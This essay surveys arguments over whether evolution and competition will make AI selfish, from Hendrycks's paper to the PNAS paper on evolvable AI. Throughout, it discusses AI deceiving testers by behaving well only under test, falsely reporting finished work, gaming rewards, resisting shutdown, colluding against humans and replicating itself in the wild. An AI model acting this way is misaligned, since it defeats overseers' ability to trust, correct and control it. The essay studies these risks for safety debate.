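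None of these traits helps in every situation. Hendrycks points out in the podcast that an AI that hoards power may lose to one that shares it with similar AIs, and that failed deception hurts the deceiver. He is more worried about AIs that pursue fitness itself. If some AIs could rewrite their own values, those that cared only about spreading would have an advantage over those that also cared about beauty or pleasure. Hendrycks calls this "fitness convergence". Other values would disappear for the same reason art disappeared among Alexander's rats.

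### Why altruism might not extend to people

Many organisms help others in ways that reduce their own chances of surviving or reproducing. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for companions that have failed to feed, and sterile worker ants tend the queen's larvae. Selection can therefore favour altruism, through several mechanisms that biologists have identified. Hendrycks reviews them and argues that most would not protect people from AI, and that some would make matters worse.

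One is kin selection, which favours helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when such help pays. As *Evolution of Cooperation* gives Hamilton's rule, selection favours altruism towards a relative when

r > c/b

Here c is the number of offspring the altruist loses, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8. Selection will therefore favour an act that loses the altruist one offspring if it gives a sibling more than two extra offspring, or a cousin more than eight. This is the basis of the saying, which Hendrycks repeats in the podcast, about sacrificing oneself for two brothers or eight cousins, though at exactly those numbers selection would neither favour nor oppose the gene for self-sacrifice.

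Relatedness (r) between a person and an AI is close to zero, so no realistic benefit would be large enough for kin selection to favor helping. Exact copies of an AI have an r of 1, so selection favors one helping another whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. Kin selection would therefore tend to make AIs loyal to one another. Hendrycks's paper states Hamilton's rule backwards, but his argument depends on the correct version.

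Reciprocity can also lead unrelated individuals to cooperate. Bats that share blood may get some back another night, and people with a reputation for helpfulness receive more help. But both kinds of reciprocity require a partner with something to offer, and Hendrycks expects people to have less and less to offer as AIs overtake them. He observes that we rarely cooperate with ravens. In the podcast, he compares people to the slow sloths who staff the vehicle licensing office in the film *Zootopia*.

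The standard reply from economists is that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything, because the more capable side gains by concentrating on what it does best. But as in the sloth example, trade brings no gain if waiting for your partner is worse than doing the job yourself. And even a worthwhile trade might not pay people enough to live on.

In group selection, groups of cooperators outcompete groups of cheats. Group selection would protect people only if mixed groups of humans and AIs did better than groups of AIs alone. In chess, teams of humans and computers beat computers for a while, but now the humans add nothing. Group selection also encourages hostility to outsiders. Chimpanzees cooperate within their own troop and treat other troops viciously, and Hendrycks expects AIs to see each other as members of their group and humans as outsiders.

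Some people hope that more intelligent AIs will be more moral. Hendrycks answers that this hope depends on reason being able to discover moral truths, on those truths being good for humans, and on AIs acting on them. Even an AI that wanted as much happiness as possible might decide that digital minds use resources more efficiently than we do, and replace us. In lecture slides also titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks makes much the same argument about commerce as about reciprocity. Commerce encourages cooperation between strangers, but AIs will have less reason to trade with us as they become more advanced.

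The paper leaves out a well-known mechanism called network reciprocity, in which cooperators do better than cheats by clustering together. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* includes it among the five mechanisms of cooperation that the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak described. Honest companies and reliable AIs might similarly prefer to deal with one another, though this would help people only as long as dealing with them was worthwhile.

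Most of Hendrycks's reasons apply to AIs that are far more capable than people and no longer need them. These reasons are much weaker while AIs still depend on people for electricity, hardware and permission to run.

### Remedies

Hendrycks has more hope for incentives, consciences and institutions, which also restrain people. In AI, the incentives are the objectives that developers reward during training, and these can go wrong. An AI that was supposed to win a boat race learned to circle through the same three targets, collecting points while it crashed into other boats and caught fire. To avoid relying on one flawed goal, Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament". The AI would simulate delegates for competing moral theories, give each theory seats according to how likely people think it is to be true, and act on the delegates' vote.

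Rewards can't remove all deception, however, because an AI may learn to recognise when it is being tested, just as Volkswagen's cars contained software that cut emissions only during inspections. Hendrycks therefore also proposes tools for examining an AI's inner workings and an artificial conscience, which is a separate component that blocks immoral actions. He acknowledges that selection could favour AIs that evade these too. Even an AI that always reported its beliefs honestly could mislead people if it had deceived itself.

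Hendrycks proposes a "Leviathan", an alliance of AIs and people that would stop any one AI from seizing power. It would be useless if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and catastrophic if the AIs conspired against humans. To prevent that, people would have to keep the AIs dependent on them, and he admits that selection would work against this dependence.

Hendrycks also wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aircraft, and to sign treaties. He recommends more safety research and advises against giving AIs legal rights for the next several decades, since rights would limit people's power to decide which AIs survive. He doesn't think any single measure is enough, but hopes that several imperfect ones will cover each other's gaps. Above all, he urges companies and countries to cooperate to "extinguish competitive pressures". In the podcast, he calls those pressures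 the largest source of risk and says that without them the evolutionary story would matter less. He therefore regards selection as a constraint that people could still escape by acting together.

### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen was not persuaded, and in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* he asked why Hendrycks, who put the chance of "doom" above 80%, had offered only verbal arguments when biology and economics are full of formal models. He also complained that the discussion of incentives relied mostly on two odd anecdotes. One is about a dog in Paris that pushed children into the Seine because people gave it a steak for each rescue. Cowen thinks the other, about people in Delhi who bred cobras to collect a bounty, is probably false.

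Cowen wanted any model to include two simple facts. First, at least in the early days, people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and few people want a ruthless assistant. Second, people can use principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to the results its employer wants. These contracts might work perfectly if AIs don't mind risk. AIs that do mind it will shirk to some extent, but any that shirked altogether would lose their funding and die out.

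Hendrycks's paper contains no such model. But he answered a similar question in the podcast, when the host suggested that buyers of self-driving cars will demand safe ones. Hendrycks agreed that cars have to be extremely reliable, but said that for most uses, including chatbots and search engines, people accept merely reasonable results. He expected companies to settle for the minimum safety they could get away with, rather than race to the bottom, and cited the Ford Pinto, whose maker, as he told it, would not spend $11 to make it safer.

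The paper also contains a partial answer to the point about pleasing people, which is that an AI can please its users by flattering them. Contracts have a related weakness, because they can reward only results that an employer can check. Still, neither answer shows that ruthless AIs would outcompete docile ones while people are choosing, and Cowen was right that a model would help settle when they would.

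According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), future work still had to establish which ideas from evolutionary game theory apply to AI. Lo and Zhao have since built a model of roughly the kind Cowen wanted, in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), to test Butler's suggestion that machines would treat us kindly because they depended on us.

In one model, an "aligned" AI uses some of its resources to help people, while a "self-directed" one uses everything for its own replication. Making humanity richer does not by itself help the aligned AI compete, because its rivals share the benefit. But AIs of the same lineage share infrastructure and can all fail at once. If people then restore mainly the AIs that have helped them, helping people makes a lineage more likely to survive such a failure.

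Suppose, for illustration, that self-directed AIs double in number each period, while aligned ones multiply by 1.5. In one period out of ten, a shared failure wipes out the whole lineage, and people restore only the aligned members. After ten periods, a lineage with no aligned members has died out, and a fully aligned lineage has grown about 38-fold. A lineage in which 40% of each generation is aligned has grown about 79-fold, the maximum possible under these assumptions. But if people restored every AI alike, or if the AIs could restore themselves, the wholly self-directed lineage would grow 512-fold and outcompete the rest.

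Helpful AI therefore spreads only if people can tell which AIs have helped them and if AIs still need people. Lo and Zhao also derive a condition similar to Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of people's rewards in place of relatedness. So selection could favour AIs that help humans even though we are not their kin.

Lo and Zhao do not expect this to last by default. Checking which AIs deserve help takes effort, and everyone benefits from better-behaved AI, so people may leave the checking to others. If the checks are unreliable, harsh penalties can favour AIs that only appear to comply. Selection may also favour some helpfulness, but too little for humans to survive. Their model supports Cowen's view of the early period and gives good reason for Hendrycks's worry about what follows. It does not show how accurately people reward good behaviour in practice, or how soon AIs will be able to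 do without people.

### From selection to selfishness

The weakest step in Hendrycks's argument is the inference that because selection occurs, it will favor selfishness. Which variants spread depends on the environment, which Lewontin's conditions don't specify. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye et al., 2026), AI agents evolved to be accurate when wrong answers cost them money, and to be brief and usually wrong when they paid for every word fragment they produced.

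Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness makes the inference look stronger than it is. Whatever spreads increases its own propagation, usually at a rival's expense in a crowded market, so selection favours selfishness in this weak sense almost by definition. A spreadsheet that replaces clerks would also count as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, even applies the term to an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret, though such an AI may be doing exactly what its owners asked.

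A much stronger conclusion, and the one that ought to worry people, is that the most influential AIs will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. Selection would bring this about only if AIs that disregard people kept spreading faster than AIs that serve them, even though people currently decide which AIs to copy. Hendrycks replies that people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices amount to natural selection. This stretches "natural selection" to cover deliberate human decisions, and Boudry and Friederich do not find the argument compelling as it stands.

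An agent that commits crimes without getting caught may well spread among the companies that profit from them. But the companies it steals from, the customers it cheats and the courts all have reasons to get rid of it, and Hendrycks's conclusion follows only if they fail.

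## The view that AI is bred by people and can stay that way

An older reason for not fearing AI is that AI never evolved, as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They wrote that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't supply any itself. We associate it with a drive to dominate because our primate ancestors used their intelligence to gain rank, which helped them have offspring. AI never went through natural selection, so it had no need of a survival instinct and can serve whatever goals we set. They cited Asian elephants as evidence that intelligence doesn't always come with a drive to dominate. The females live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance.

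The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same case in 2018, in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*. He pointed out that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody expects them to carry off cattle. In his view, an AI that people designed could be as obliging as the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which barbecue themselves for humans to eat. Chess programs fit this view. Boudry observes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that they now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program can act only on a chessboard, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about an AI agent with access to a bank account.

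None of this answers Hendrycks, because Zador, LeCun and Pinker assume that AI doesn't evolve, and he argues that it already does. If he is right, their evolutionary account of human aggression is a reason to expect aggression in AI. Their reassurance therefore depends on AI not evolving. The writer Abbas Raza stated this condition openly in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he doubted that anything less than "a fully Darwinian process of evolution" could give an AI purposes of its own.

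A drive to survive may also come from sources other than natural selection. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, almost any goal gives an AI a reason to protect itself, since it can't achieve the goal once someone switches it off. Boudry replies in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that this thesis rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. In their joint paper, Boudry and Friederich set the thesis aside and discuss only whether evolution will make AI selfish.

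### What dogs show about selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dogs do too. Yet most dog breeds are meek and obedient, because people kill dogs that attack humans or keep those dogs from breeding. The traits that selection produces depend on who controls reproduction and what they are looking for.

They conclude that Hendrycks's argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Set out in steps, it runs:

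1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, so they undergo natural selection.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish, dominant creatures.
3. AI systems will therefore tend to become selfish and dominant.

The first step is true in the minimal sense of natural selection, which includes breeding by people, but the second is true only of blind selection. Hendrycks defended his broad use of the term in an appendix, arguing that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs in both cases. But Hendrycks's conclusion is about which traits result, and those depend heavily on whether the selection is natural or artificial.

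Their test of domestication is whether people control reproduction. House cats only partly pass, since most choose their own mates, but AI systems pass easily. People also mostly want AI to be harmless. When a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his wife, its maker hurries to correct it. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whom they quote, expected that a system that didn't do what we wanted would "soon die out", while those even slightly better at serving us would multiply.

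The objection is logically sound, because the two steps don't lead to the conclusion unless the selection is blind. But it doesn't show that AI will stay tame. For that to happen, breeders must want tame AI, be able to recognise it, and be able to keep choosing it even when their rivals may want something else.

### Spaniel genes and fighting dogs

Hendrycks could reply that AI is selfish in his broad sense whoever does the selecting, because any AI that spreads is promoting its own kind. Boudry and Friederich answer with an example about genes, which Dawkins called selfish as a metaphor. Bodies die, but copies of a gene can last for many generations, so biologists can often explain a trait by asking which gene benefits from it. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people find them cute and breed from the dogs that have them. One could also say that cunning genes manipulate breeders by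 growing floppy ears, but the breeders' preference already explains the ears. The metaphor is useful mainly when no intelligent agent is doing the selecting.

Even where the metaphor of the selfish gene is useful, we can't infer from it how an individual will behave. Genes that are selfish in Dawkins's sense can build altruistic animals, such as a bee that dies defending its hive. So even if we called a chatbot's code selfish because people keep copying it, we couldn't conclude that the chatbot would act selfishly towards its users.

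Breeders can select for traits that harm people. Boudry gives the example of cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as addictive as possible. He correctly attributes the harm to the companies' pursuit of profit rather than to blind evolution, but smokers are harmed either way. If companies selected chatbots for how long people kept talking to them, the result could be just as harmful, even though people were still doing the selecting.

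Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight, and those dogs sometimes attack their owners. An army might select AI systems for how well they kill, and those systems would still be domesticated because people would control which ones were copied.

Biologists disagree about what domestication is. In *Response to*, Spengler and Oliveira (2026) defend one definition, though they largely accept that it removes the distinction between domesticated species and species that only live alongside people. Control of reproduction is a narrower test. It suits the argument about AI because it separates a model that a company chooses to release from a program that copies itself, though it doesn't measure how well the company knows the model it has chosen.

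### Breeding foxes for tameness

The best-known domestication experiment shows how quickly breeders can change an animal's temperament. In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, for tameness alone. He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms, according to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*. In each generation, the team bred only the foxes that responded to a human experimenter in a friendly way, such as by wagging their tails. These were about 5% of the males and 20% of the females. The team occasionally brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding.

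At first, most of the foxes were fearful or aggressive when someone reached towards them with a gloved hand, as *Human Social Evolution* describes. Several generations later, most sought human contact. *The domestication of the larynx* reports that the first unplanned changes, including floppy ears, curly tails and white spots, appeared within six generations.

Rough arithmetic shows why the change was so fast. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5% of males average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the tamest 20% of females about 1.4. (A standard deviation measures how widely a trait is spread around its average.) Each pup has one parent from each group, so the parents average about 1.7. Multiplying this by the heritability of tameness gives the expected gain among the pups. If heritability is 0.3, each generation would be about half a standard deviation tamer than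 the last. After six generations, the average fox would be as tame as the tamest one in a thousand of the original stock.

Critics have since attacked the experiment as a model of how people first tamed wild animals. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced Belyaev's foxes to eastern Canada. Farmers had already bred their ancestors in captivity for about 50 years, so the foxes were not wild when he began. Lord and colleagues also questioned whether selection for tameness brings a standard set of other changes, known as the domestication syndrome. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but calls their test for the syndrome too restrictive. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* offers another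 explanation.

According to ScienceAlert, the critics accept that Belyaev bred tamer foxes, and researchers have done the same with wild-caught rats. This result matters most to the argument about AI because it shows that strict selection by people can reverse a temperament within a few generations. The disputed part is also relevant, because if selecting for one trait often changes others, developers who select for helpfulness may get traits they never asked for.

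Belyaev also had an advantage that AI developers may lack. A fox's reaction to the glove was good evidence of how it would react to people in general, because no fox knew that its chance of breeding depended on the test.

### Aircraft and reactors

Dog breeders can usually take their time, but AI companies are racing one another. Boudry and Friederich therefore ask whether competition might produce dangerous AI even if no company wants it. They answer by citing the history of two other risky technologies.

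Flying has become much safer while airlines have competed for passengers. Engineers learned more about the physics and designed more reliable systems, and national and international regulators imposed standards. Passengers care about safety above all, so an airline that neglects it can lose their business. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements helped bankrupt the company.

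Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, even counting its accidents and waste, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards. Some analysts now think nuclear safety rules are excessive. Critics also feared that civilian reactors would spread nuclear weapons. Reactors did sometimes help weapons programmes in the early years, but governments have also offered civilian technology to persuade other states not to build weapons.

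These cases refute the claim that competition always makes technology more dangerous, but they don't show that competition alone makes it safer. Regulators and courts were responsible for much of the safety in both industries, and Boudry and Friederich make their conclusion conditional on that involvement. The cases also differ in who gets hurt. A plane crash harms the airline's own customers, so they have a strong reason to choose a careful airline. People who buy electricity seldom know which reactor it came from, and an accident mostly harms those who live nearby. In his plain-language account of their paper, Boudry thinks public fear of radiation was the main cause of nuclear safety, apart from the technology itself. An AI that defrauds strangers on its owner's behalf is more like a reactor than an airliner. Its customers may be satisfied, so the pressure for safety would have to come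 from everyone else.

Two successes are also a small sample. In Boudry's own example of cigarettes, competing companies made the product more addictive because addicted customers buy more.

Competition between states raises a similar worry. Boudry argues that governments, including those of Russia and China, may want killer robots, but not ones that turn on the people who built them. This is a good reason to think that no state will deliberately choose a disloyal AI, but a state could still choose one by mistake because it had no time to test it.

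Boudry and Friederich concede two differences between AI and these older technologies. One is that AI has more uses. Reactor inspectors can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, and inspectors trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can watch for uranium enrichment and plutonium reprocessing. But AI might help someone make a biological weapon, concentrate political power in a few hands, or seize computing power for itself, and regulators may not foresee every danger. They reply that more uses also mean more tests and more rules, all devised by people with some foresight. They see no reason why having more uses would favour selfishness, even if it makes safety harder to achieve.

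The other difference is that engineers know how a reactor works but understand much less about how a large AI model produces its answers. Boudry and Friederich argue that this doesn't make developers' selection blind, because breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. Some breeding experiments went wrong, as when potato varieties turned out poisonous, and plant breeders still bombard seeds with radiation to see what comes up. But breeders can choose the plants and animals they like without understanding heredity.

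This answer works for traits that breeders can see. People who ate a poisonous potato soon found out, and an owner knows when a dog has bitten someone. But a breeder can't select against a fault that appears once in a million uses, or only in circumstances that no tester tried. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) raises this difficulty about rare catastrophic failures.

### AI that only pretends to be tame

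A clever AI might also work out what aims its makers want it to have and pretend to have them. It would then pass every test and be released, although its makers would have rejected it had they known its real aims. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI that understood its situation would try to subvert its own domestication. But an AI that hides selfish aims must already have them, so this argument risks assuming the selfishness it was meant to explain. They add that a Darwinian version would require AIs to gradually become more selfish over many generations without developers ever noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

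The charge of circularity holds against the argument that deception makes AI selfish in the first place, but not against two related arguments.

An AI can have a reason to deceive without being selfish. By Boudry and Friederich's definition, an AI is selfish if its own survival, and perhaps its reproduction, is among its unconditional goals. Suppose that an AI cares only about protecting forests and realises that its developers would retrain it if they knew. It then has a reason to hide this goal for the sake of the forests. To explain the deception, we only have to assume that the AI has some goal its makers would reject. This is again the argument from instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich had set aside.

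Selection can also act on variation whatever its source, and a few badly behaved models might arise by chance or from imitating people. These models don't need to intend any deception. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, gives the example of a moth that has deceptive wing markings but no idea that it is deceiving anyone. A model that behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere would survive selection in the same way, whatever its reasons, if it had any.

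Suppose developers have 1,000 variants of a model, and their tests catch nine in ten of those that misbehave openly.

| Variant | Before testing | After testing |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves well everywhere | 900 | 900 |
| Misbehaves openly | 90 | 9 |
| Behaves well only in tests | 10 | 10 |

Testing has cut bad variants from 10% of the total to about 2%. Variants that behave well only in tests have risen slightly, from 1% of the total to 1.1%, but they now make up more than half of the bad variants, up from a tenth. The remaining bad behaviour is therefore harder to find.

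These hidden variants would also need an advantage to take over from the 900 good ones, which pass the tests just as easily. If misbehaving in use made them spread 10% faster, they would outnumber the good ones after 48 rounds of selection. With two releases a year, that would take 24 years, and developers would have many chances to notice. If companies chose among agents every week, it would take less than a year. Boudry and Friederich's argument that selection needs a gradual build-up is therefore stronger than their charge of circularity, but how hard that requirement is to meet depends on the speed of selection.

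Boudry has since gone further and denied that language models deceive in the full sense. He argues that deception in biology benefits something, ultimately the deceiver's genes, whereas a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone. In his view, a model that appears to deceive is continuing a story in the manner of the people whose writing it learned from. He grants that this can still be worrying.

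But a model's future can depend on whether it fools people. If an agent falsely reports that it has finished a job and the customer believes it, the customer may rate it more highly and order more work like it. This is the kind of feedback loop Boudry requires, even though it includes a person. Boudry points out that labs retrain models when they catch them deceiving, but this penalises only the deception that labs detect.

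### Drexler on what selection acts upon

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Boudry and Friederich compare AI to an animal that people breed, but Drexler doubts that AI is like an animal at all. He published his essay in November 2025 as *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* and revised it in January 2026 as *The Resource Frame*.

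In biology, selection acts on whole organisms. Every creature alive today descends from ancestors that all survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation comes before every other ability. Drexler argues that in machine learning, selection acts on the parts and methods people use to make AI systems.

| What people select | What they keep |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Settings that reduce errors on training tasks |
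| Architectures | Designs that learn and perform efficiently |
| Training procedures | Methods that reliably produce useful systems |
| Training data | Collections that lead to the desired behaviour |

None of these criteria rewards an individual system for staying in existence. Training also learns from failures, since an unsuccessful set of parameters still provides information about how to adjust them, whereas an animal that dies young passes nothing on. It is also often unclear what the surviving individual would be. One product may call up dozens of models for a few seconds each, and many copies of a system can pool what they have learned without any one of them needing to last. Drexler thinks we should regard AI as a resource that people can organise, instead of a creature with drives.

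Drexler's argument is strongest for training and weaker for selection among finished products, because companies and customers keep or drop whole systems. He allows for this, and compares it to breeding domestic animals for usefulness and charm. If people found it hard to part with some AI systems, those systems would last longer, as Hendrycks fears, even if survival had never been a training objective.

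Drexler also qualifies the idea that AI has no instincts to overcome. Dogs still bite because breeders have changed the wolf only superficially, and sheep still struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of domestication, as Boudry observes. AI has no such wild ancestor. But language models learn from the writing of people who want to live and to have power, and Drexler accepts that they can reproduce behaviour aimed at survival and power when the context prompts it. He thinks these patterns are easier to change than an animal's drives, because they depend on context and nothing else in the system is built around them.

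He worries most that AI will become very good at pleasing us. Social media algorithms did what companies selected them to do, which was to hold people's attention, but they have also encouraged addiction and political polarisation. Domesticated AI poses this danger even if people keep control of its reproduction.

Drexler proposes dividing large tasks among systems that plan, carry out and check the work, and leaving the important decisions to people. He thinks the burden of proof is on those who expect capable AI to become dangerous, because they must show that every design does, and he can refute them by showing that some don't. That is enough to answer someone who thinks intelligence itself brings a drive for power, but Hendrycks's claim is about which designs will spread. A safe design could still lose customers to a rival that is faster because no person has to approve its decisions.

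### If AI goes feral

Like their opponents, Boudry and Friederich expect that if AI systems evolved by blind selection, competing for survival over many generations with nobody in control, some would seek dominance and resist being switched off. They borrow an illustration from Domingos, who imagined an army trying to breed the ultimate soldier by walling off ten thousand square miles around a robot factory and letting millions of robots fight for control of it. The winners copy themselves, and each generation is deadlier than the last.

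Such a contest could begin because someone set it up deliberately or because AI systems escaped by accident, though escaped systems might plan their own development instead of evolving blindly. Boudry and Friederich expect blind selection to matter less as intelligence grows. Working on the paper brought their views closer together. Friederich became less worried that evolution would make AI selfish, though he still fears other disasters. Boudry came to take the evolutionary danger more seriously.

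In 2026 Boudry also conceded it was plausible that AI systems would at some point reproduce in the wild, through accident or malice, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Such agents would be hard to eradicate, because each attempt would spare the ones best at evading it, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind.

Domestication might not make escape much harder. Breeding often leaves animals less fit for life in the wild. A dairy cow, for example, gives far more milk than its wild ancestors but depends on people to look after it. Even so, *Getting Back to Nature* describes feral populations that have established themselves. With AI, usefulness and independence may go together, because an agent that can write software and manage servers for a customer has some of the skills it would need to keep itself running on its own.

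Even so, Boudry doesn't think feral AI would end the world. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without catastrophe, and he expects domesticated AI to help hunt down the feral kind. Only an AI that improved itself too fast for anyone to respond could win outright, and he considers that very implausible, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. He mentions one exception, the large animals that humans drove to extinction in the late Pleistocene, but says feral AI would face opponents more capable than those animals were. Parasites die if they kill all their hosts, so the comparison with them is reassuring only while feral AI needs people to maintain its hardware and power supply.

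## The view that AI able to evolve on its own is close

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry think feral AI may be close, whereas Boudry thinks it is still a long way off. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded the AI laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist. In April 2026 they published *Evolvable AI* in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they define evolvable AI as systems whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution".

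### Breeders and ecosystems

In what the paper calls a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control the copying. For example, a developer breeds prompts by having a language model write 50 versions, testing them all and keeping the best. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets a standard. Systems copy themselves in an open environment, and the fit ones are those that end up with the most copies. According to the abstract, cheating, parasitism and deception reliably appear under these conditions, even in very simple systems. One example is Tierra, a "digital soup" in which short programs competed for memory and some became parasites.

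As Boudry points out, this is nearly the same distinction that he and Friederich drew between domesticated and feral AI. Hendrycks holds that competition between AI companies is already natural selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the weaker claim that the breeder scenario can turn into the ecosystem one.

One reason for this view is that AI systems are taking over parts of the breeder's job. Researchers have built agents that reward themselves, deploy themselves and improve their own learning rules. Boudry examines the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code. He argues that this is still breeding, because people choose the coding tests that determine which agents have descendants. He is right about that system, but people would have little role in breeding agents that set their own tests and launched their own copies.

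Deception could also lead to AI that evolves on its own. In their July 2026 reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues argue that an AI able to deceive people gains leverage over them, which it could use to obtain the means of copying itself with heritable variation. Ordinary training might produce the deception, and evolution would start afterwards. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission in experiments, though they grant that the copying is not yet a result of evolution.

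### A different threshold

Much of the debate about AI risk concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every mental task. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call that threshold arbitrary. They think a more important threshold may be the point at which an evolving AI is complex enough to evolve further complexity. Spiegelman's RNA molecules never reached that point, since they evolved only into molecules that multiplied faster.

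An evolving system doesn't have to be intelligent to be dangerous. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more intelligent than itself. It also warns that people and AI draw on the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system will eventually divert some that people need to live. If such a system started with a millionth of the world's computing power and doubled its share every month, it would have all of it in 20 months. This assumes that nobody interferes, and it may be fairly easy to interfere with a program that is no more intelligent than a virus.

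The rabies virus also had a very long time to evolve. Boudry makes this point about the coronavirus behind COVID-19, whose ancestors went through blind selection in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has been domesticated throughout its history. How reassuring this is depends on how fast AI could evolve. Living things mostly have to wait for useful mutations, but AI could pass on what it has learned, improve itself by design, and borrow code from unrelated systems. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* likens this borrowing to bacteria picking up resistance genes from other bacteria.

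Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, work out how much difference this makes by comparing three ways a population can adapt after its environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, individuals inherit a fixed behaviour and the better-suited ones multiply. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit what they learned. In agent-directed evolution, individuals also produce several variants of themselves, test these and keep the best.

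In the model, each individual chooses between two actions, A and B, and in each generation only one of them works. If A works with probability p, a lineage grows fastest over the long run when a fraction p of its members choose A. A lineage in which the fraction is f instead loses, on average, this much logarithmic growth per generation:

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose A works 80% of the time, but most lineages are split evenly between A and B. Then R is about 0.19, and a lineage with the right split grows by about 21% per generation relative to the others. It needs about 36 generations to match them if it starts at a thousandth of their size, and about 72 if it starts at a millionth. With Lamarckian inheritance, the initial rarity of the right split stops mattering, because every lineage can learn it. If each generation halved its distance from the best split, an evenly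 split lineage would have 79% of its members choosing A after five generations.

So Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have good grounds for expecting AI to adapt much faster than animals do. But a breeder can use the faster methods too, so speed alone doesn't free AI from human control. Speed also doesn't always help the AI. Lo and Zhao prove that if an agent judges its variants by the wrong standard, producing more variants only brings it to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its scores keep rising. They conclude that independent evaluation has to keep pace with the AI's own development.

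### What would count as a major transition

The full title of the PNAS paper calls evolvable AI a threat of "a new major transition in evolution". Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the term "major transition" for a few turning points in the history of life, such as the origin of chromosomes and of multicellular animals. Some changed how living things store and transmit information. Others also produced a new kind of individual that selection could act on as a unit. The biologist Paul Rainey distinguishes these two kinds of transition in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*.

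The complex cell, from which all animals and plants descend, shows how a new individual can arise. It began as two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, that lived and reproduced separately. After the archaeon's line engulfed the bacterium, the two came to replicate as one, and selection acted on them together (Rainey, 2023). From then on, a bacterium that multiplied fast enough to kill its host would have died too. The bacterium's descendants lost most of their genes and became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes. The genes in mitochondria still resemble those of living bacteria, which is evidence of the merger.

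Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe a possible "Life 2.0", in which both what evolves and what it is made of would change. This would require AI systems to form populations and reproduce without people, with heritable variation in their parameters, prompts and code. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research release, Szathmáry warns that such AI may "replace or at least dominate humans". Replacing humans would not by itself create a new kind of individual, just as the success of mammals after the dinosaurs did not. The theory of major evolutionary transitions also doesn't imply that another is due. According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Maynard Smith and Szathmáry held that the earlier transitions could easily not have happened and that there may be no more.

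Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg see a different possibility in the same theory. In a 2025 PNAS article, they ask whether people and AI might merge into one evolutionary individual, with people supplying reproduction and energy and AI coordinating information. Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see. AI already influences whom people meet and which jobs they get, people train AI that then shapes their behaviour, and they increasingly rely on it to remember and decide. Hochberg says there that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since in many past transitions the parts lost their autonomy but the resulting organisms were more stable.

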